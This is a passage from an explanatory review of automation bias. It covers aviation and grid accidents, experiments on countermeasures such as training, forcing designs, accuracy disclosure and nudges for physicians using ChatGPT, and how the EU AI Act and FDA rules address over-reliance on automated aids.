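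Air France crews on the A330 and the similar A340 reported nine incidents of lost airspeed readings between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of them with a stall warning. After the crash of Flight 447, the airline searched its stored flight data and found six more that crews had not reported in the usual way. If those 15 flights and Flight 447 were the only ones, one in 16 ended in a crash. The true share is probably lower, because six of the 15 were found only by searching and there may be others. Nobody counted how often crews in these incidents followed the flight-director bars without coming to harm.

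The same gap affects what investigators conclude about training. American Airlines had taught well over 95% of its pilots about a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, in which a Thai Airways crew lost track of their position while working with the flight computer. The Cali pilots had probably taken that course. Aeronautica Civil concluded that warning crews about over-reliance on automation and advising them to turn it off is not enough. The accident shows that such training can fail, but not how many other crews remembered the lesson, because they landed safely and nobody wrote a report about them.

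Accidents are also an unrepresentative sample of errors. A wrong output becomes a disaster only if every later check fails, so the people in accident reports will always seem to have checked nothing. At Cali, choosing the wrong beacon led to a crash only because the crew was also descending in the dark among mountains, outside radar coverage, with the speedbrakes out. If the same pilot had chosen the same beacon over flat country, he would have lost a few minutes.

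### Where the blame goes

Investigators can explain the same event differently depending on where they stop in the chain of causes. IT World Canada reported the task force's interim finding that a software failure "may have contributed significantly" to the 2003 blackout. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which coordinated reliability standards for the North American grid, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and traced the blackout to decisions, actions and failures to act by people and organisations. Both accounts can be true. NERC's is more useful for deciding who must fix what, since nobody can hold a program responsible, but a researcher studying how silent alarms affect operators learns more from the interim finding.

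The last person to use the system can also get the blame. Aeronautica Civil states that the flight crew's actions caused the Cali accident, and it lists the database's naming rules and the vanishing waypoints among the contributing factors. BEA states that it does not apportion blame, and many of its recommendations concern training, displays and oversight.

Moray objected that the word "complacency" blames operators without showing that they monitored too little. Accident reports rarely contain the figures needed to answer this objection. Without those figures, calling an operator "complacent" means little more than that the operator missed something that later turned out to matter.

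In its guide to flying in Latin America, American Airlines warned its pilots that "the greatest danger is pilot complacency" and gave them a good deal of practical advice on terrain and on knowing their position. But the crew of Flight 965 had not been told, in the guide or anywhere else, that the beacon marked R on their chart had a different name in the computer.

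## Tests of countermeasures and what regulators require

Unlike accident reports, experiments can show whether a remedy works, because researchers give it to some people and withhold it from others. The researchers also need to measure how people respond when the aid is right, because a remedy that made people reject all advice would eliminate commission errors but make the aid useless.

### Warnings, prompts and a second person

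In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka tested three remedies on the flight-monitoring task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

The researchers told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. They told the rest that they must check and that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In the pairs, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems.

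| What the crew learned about checking | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

Crews that learned about the two errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, a third fewer than crews told only that they could check. The "Verify" prompt and the second person made no significant difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

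The evidence for the training is weaker than the report suggests. With 32 crews in each group, the published averages and standard deviations give an F ratio (a measure of how far groups differ beyond chance) of about 3.8, not the reported 12.8. With the lower ratio, the gap between 3.84 and 2.59 is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 could easily be. The experiment therefore does not firmly establish that explaining the errors works better than just ordering people to check.

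The prompt may have failed because it appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, and so gave no clue about which ones to check. It also could not help with omission errors, since it never appeared when the aid gave no instruction. Training had a similar weakness against omission errors. Each instruction reminds a trained student that the aid can be wrong, but nothing reminds her to look for an event the aid has missed.

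It is more surprising that a second person didn't help. The crews missed about 31% of the unannounced events on average. If one person misses 31%, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%. Skitka suggests social loafing, and cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone. Having to do arithmetic may also have kept the co-pilots from watching.

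A second person does help in some other tasks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites earlier work in which two people searching the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one. Both people only had to search the image, whereas Skitka's co-pilots had something else to do.

Skitka does not report whether the trained crews ignored more of the aid's correct instructions or responded more slowly. The experiment also did not test how long any effects of the training last, because the students started the task soon after it. Letting people experience the aid's failures during training seems more promising, given the AutoCAMS results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores despite their 20 hours of instruction on language models.

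### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can change the order of work instead of asking people to be careful. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make a person think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative diagnosis before deciding.

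Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. Each worker saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the scored questions it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates. In one design, workers answered before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other workers saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI.

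| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it when the AI was right | Found it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Buçinca and colleagues do not report accuracy for the questions on which the AI was right, so the figures here are estimates based on the overall scores and the share of questions on which it was wrong. They suggest that the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when it was right. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall difference was not significant. If the same effects held at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong on more than about one question in five.

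When the AI was wrong, workers using the forcing designs still did much worse than workers with no AI. No forcing design was significantly better than the others, so there is no evidence here that committing to an answer first works better than waiting half a minute for the AI's suggestion. The wait slows the work, and workers rated the forcing designs as more complex.

People who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among workers high in this trait and from 3% to 6% among the others. Chance could explain the second increase. Both groups improved substantially at finding the right ingredient to remove, and the difference between them appeared when they also had to choose the best replacement.

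The participants were paid online workers judging unfamiliar material, and the result does not always carry over to other decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition.

Forcing designs may be of little use to someone who knows about the contrary evidence and defers to the machine anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call this strong automation bias, and call following the aid without consulting the evidence weak automation bias. They propose creating friction with "reflection machines", which are meant to make users think about their reasoning, and "defeaters", a philosophical term for considerations that undermine a belief. They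 argue for these tools on philosophical grounds. In AutoCAMS, only one student clearly knew that the readings contradicted the aid and still followed it, so for that kind of task, getting people to take in the evidence is probably the more urgent problem.

### Hiding the marks on a mammogram

Kunar tested the order of work on a search task that resembles breast screening. Each of her two experiments had 20 participants, mostly students of about 19, who searched 1,000 mammograms under each condition. A hundred of the images contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of these cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 of the images with cancer, and left 20 unmarked.

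In one experiment, participants either saw the software's marks immediately or gave an answer first and then always saw them. Those who answered first missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared immediately, and they raised no more false alarms. The improvement came mainly from images on which the software had marked the wrong place. This remedy again did little when the software marked nothing, as the difference there was not significant.

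Answering first also made participants miss more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% compared with 6%. Kunar suggests that people who have already decided there is no cancer are more likely to dismiss a mark that contradicts them. If Kunar's overall figures give equal weight to correctly marked, wrongly marked and unmarked cancers, answering first prevented about 14.5 misses for every 100 cancers on which the software failed. On that assumption, answering first would cause more misses than it prevented if the software failed on fewer than about a quarter of cancers.

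The extra time was small in the laboratory. Participants took about 1.3 seconds to give the first answer and half a second to give the second. Half a second is too short to search the image again, so they seem mostly to have reconsidered the marked spot. A radiologist who reads carefully would lose more time.

In Kunar's other experiment, participants answered first and could then ask to see the software's marks, which they did on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. A clinic that used the software this way would recall fewer healthy women but also find fewer cancers, largely because its readers would often work without the marks.

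Kunar's results conflict with earlier work by Trafton Drew and others, whose software showed its result only after a user clicked on part of the image. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 31 participants searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The software helped slightly when targets were rare, and its misses did not affect performance. Kunar notes that Drew's group awarded points for good searches, which may have encouraged people to consult the software more often. Drew's group also compared on-demand marks only with having no software, not with automatic marks.

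Asking people to search an image before they see the software's marks may make that first search less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and others in which people covered less of the image when they knew the marks would follow than when they had no software. Alberdi and colleagues had described this as a safety-net effect. Kunar argues that her own results contradict it, because answering first led to fewer misses. But she compared answering first with seeing the marks immediately, while Du-Crow's comparison was with having no software. A first search could therefore be less thorough than an unaided one and still be better than a search that starts with the marks.

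### Telling people how accurate the aid is

One possible remedy that Bengio and colleagues list is to help users form accurate expectations of a system. The simplest way is to tell users how often the system is right. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested this with more than 600 people who had no medical training. Participants searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The software correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and half of the participants using each version knew its percentage.

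Knowing the figure did not change how many cancers people missed. It made them more willing to report a cancer, and they raised more false alarms when the software marked 33% or 67% of cancers, but not with the most accurate software. Their overall ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue was slightly worse.

Kunar and colleagues attribute the harm to over-reliance, according to *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, the Psychonomic Society's summary of the study, but that explanation fits the results poorly. People who trusted the software more should also have missed more of the cancers it left unmarked, yet total misses did not rise. Learning that the software finds only a third of cancers could just as easily make people suspicious of unmarked tissue, which would produce more false alarms.

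The result also looks less alarming when compared with people who had no software. The groups that knew the software's accuracy did not have a significantly different number of false alarms from people without it. The group that used the least accurate version without knowing its accuracy had significantly fewer than people without software. For that version, stating the accuracy seems to have removed a benefit of the software, not made people worse than they would have been alone.

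The figure that participants received was also the wrong one for judging whether a mark was correct. They were told that even the best version would highlight the cancer only 83% of the time, but just 10 of its 58 marks (17%) were correct. Of the others, 47 were on healthy images and one was in the wrong place on an image with cancer. Researchers could test whether it helps to state both the share of cancers marked and the share of marks that are correct.

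The wording of a warning also matters. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people searched more thoroughly after hearing that the software was more fallible. A general warning that an aid makes mistakes may therefore affect people differently from a percentage they have to interpret. However, thorough searching takes time, which is wasted on images where the aid is right.

### Confidence displays and explanations

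Unlike an overall accuracy figure, which is the same for every case, a confidence display can show users which cases to check, provided the aid is less confident when it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version that showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain, but it did not perform significantly differently from the version with explanations alone. Participants may not have known how to use the number. A display would also fail if the AI were confident in its mistakes, and might then discourage users from checking.

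*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations are supposed to let people judge each recommendation, but reading every explanation takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is generally competent, which would explain these results.

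Explanations seem to help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if using them to check the answer took less effort than solving the problem without the AI. This fits the rule that people should check when *p × q × L* is greater than *c*, since a useful explanation makes a check easier or more likely to catch an error.

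Suppose an AI extracts an emissions figure from a company report. If it highlights the line the figure came from, a checker can compare the two in a few seconds. A paragraph about why the figure is plausible takes longer to read, gives the checker nothing to compare, and may make a wrong figure more convincing. Highlighting the source line should save time and help people accept correct figures as well as reject wrong ones, although it could mislead someone who doesn't notice that a different line was the relevant one.

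Some diagnoses are hard to check even when the model explains them. A model can list the symptoms that support its diagnosis, but the doctor still has to know which other diseases cause those symptoms and whether the model left out a finding. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check independently. Explanations may therefore be least useful for the diagnoses that doctors most need help checking.

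### Making people answer for their decisions

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, as the effort-saving explanation predicts. On the flight-monitoring task, students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than students who were not.

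Jovchevski and colleagues also report that students in that experiment who believed computers make better decisions made somewhat more commission errors, but the relationship was weak. In the group's earlier work, where all the evidence was easy to see, such beliefs strongly predicted whether people followed a computer against contrary evidence. When people have to look for information, their attention and effort, which accountability should change, seem to matter more than their opinion of computers.

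The professional pilots in Mosier's simulator study did not respond the same way, and a small bonus made no difference to the people who checked emissions figures. Accountability may work best on people who would otherwise feel little responsibility. Having a stake in the task may have a similar effect. Three studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* gave experts tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. But experts also know more, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a stake.

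Accountability could also make people defer more. A doctor who wrongly overrides an aid may find it harder to defend herself than one who followed bad advice from it. Staff held accountable mainly for speed have a reason to skip checks. To avoid these effects, an employer would need to hold people accountable for whether they used the available evidence, and give them time to use it.

### A trial of nudges for physicians

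In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy designed for language models. They asked 72 physicians to diagnose six fictional patients and randomly assigned them to receive recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without a nudge. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All of the physicians had training in AI, and the trial's registration required at least ten hours of instruction in using a language model.

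The nudge had two parts. The physicians saw an "anchor", ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, which was meant to keep them from expecting too much or too little of it. For each case they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived by averaging results from three language models from different families. The light was meant to draw attention to recommendations that needed more scrutiny. Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

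Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Qazi and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in June 2026, and the trial has not yet been replicated.

According to Syfrah's copy of the registration, the main question was whether the nudge reduces uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The trial's abstract gives only one average for all six cases, without separate results for wrong and right recommendations, so readers can't answer that question directly from it. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so if all six cases counted equally, the effect for wrong recommendations and the effect for right ones must add up to about 15.2 points, but very different pairs of effects could produce that total.

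| Effect when ChatGPT is right (assumed) | Effect when ChatGPT is wrong (implied) | Average effect if ChatGPT were wrong on 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points better | 10.2 points better | 5.3 points better |
| No change | 15.2 points better | 0.8 points better |
| 3 points worse | 18.2 points better | 1.9 points worse |

In the last row, the nudge makes physicians reject some good advice, and it does more harm than good if ChatGPT is wrong in fewer than about 14% of cases. In the first row, a green light makes physicians more willing to accept good advice, so the nudge would be worth using even with a very accurate model. A hospital would need the separate results to know which row is closer to the truth. It would also need to know how much time the nudge adds, which the abstract does not report.

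The physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test does not indicate which three recommendations the researchers had altered. If that accuracy was high, the anchor alone would have encouraged too much trust in the recommendations, half of which were wrong.

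In effect, the light also gave the physicians a second opinion from three other models, so they could have scored higher by following it without getting any better at checking. That would still help patients, but the physicians would then depend on the light instead of the original aid. A physician who examines only the cases with a warning light will miss errors in the cases with a green light.

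Planted errors are also a favourable test for such a light, because other models may easily recognise a mistake that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise good answer. ChatGPT's own mistakes may more often involve cases that are difficult for every model, and the other three would then tend to approve them. A trial using a model's natural errors could measure how much of the benefit remains.

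### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

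Skitka's training on omission and commission errors comes close to testing awareness directly. It reduced only commission errors, even though the students had heard the explanation shortly before the task. A provider might try to meet the duty with a paragraph in a manual that an overseer reads once, but there is little reason to expect that to work as well.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the duty is hard to enforce, since an authority would have to establish whether someone was enabled to be aware of a bias. The Act also places the duty mainly on providers, although the organisation that uses a system decides how many cases each person must review and how quickly. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself instead of requiring only awareness of it.

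The experiments support much of this criticism. Awareness of automation bias does not give an overseer time to check outputs or evidence to check them against. She could know about the bias and still approve wrong outputs because she has only seconds for each. Jovchevski and colleagues even argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. Article 14 also sensibly requires overseers to understand a system's limits, but Kunar's 2024 experiment shows that an accuracy figure alone may not improve their decisions.

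The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching a face on camera to a list. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs shared a screen and did no better than people working alone. Two separate reviewers could still make the same mistake if both start from the software's suggested match, so the rule would be safer if each compared the images before seeing the software's result.

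In the United States, software that advises clinicians is exempt by law from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions and relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options.

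Users need to be able to review the basis for a recommendation to verify it, but that does not ensure that they will. Eleven of the AutoCAMS students opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. The evidence on explanations suggests a more demanding test of whether the software makes an error quicker to find than it would be without help. It is less clear whether the 2026 change will increase automation bias. The icing and AutoCAMS experiments gave conflicting results on whether recommending actions does more harm, and neither compared one recommendation with several.

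The FDA has a more specific rule for mammography software. According to Kunar, it requires readers to view the image without the software's marks before they see them. This procedure reduced misses in her experiment, but American clinics working under the rule saw no clear benefit from the older software. Readers can look first without recording a decision, and those who know the marks are coming can keep the first look brief. Kunar recommends making the procedure the default everywhere, but also recommends that clinics warn readers to consider every mark properly, because of the extra misses on correctly marked cancers.

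Aviation rules put more emphasis on assigning someone to monitor. US airline regulations require a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's procedures. This gives one person a defined task, which Skitka's co-pilots had only in part. The protection depends on what the procedures contain and whether crews follow them under pressure. When the Cali crew were short of time, they skipped a cross-check that their airline required.
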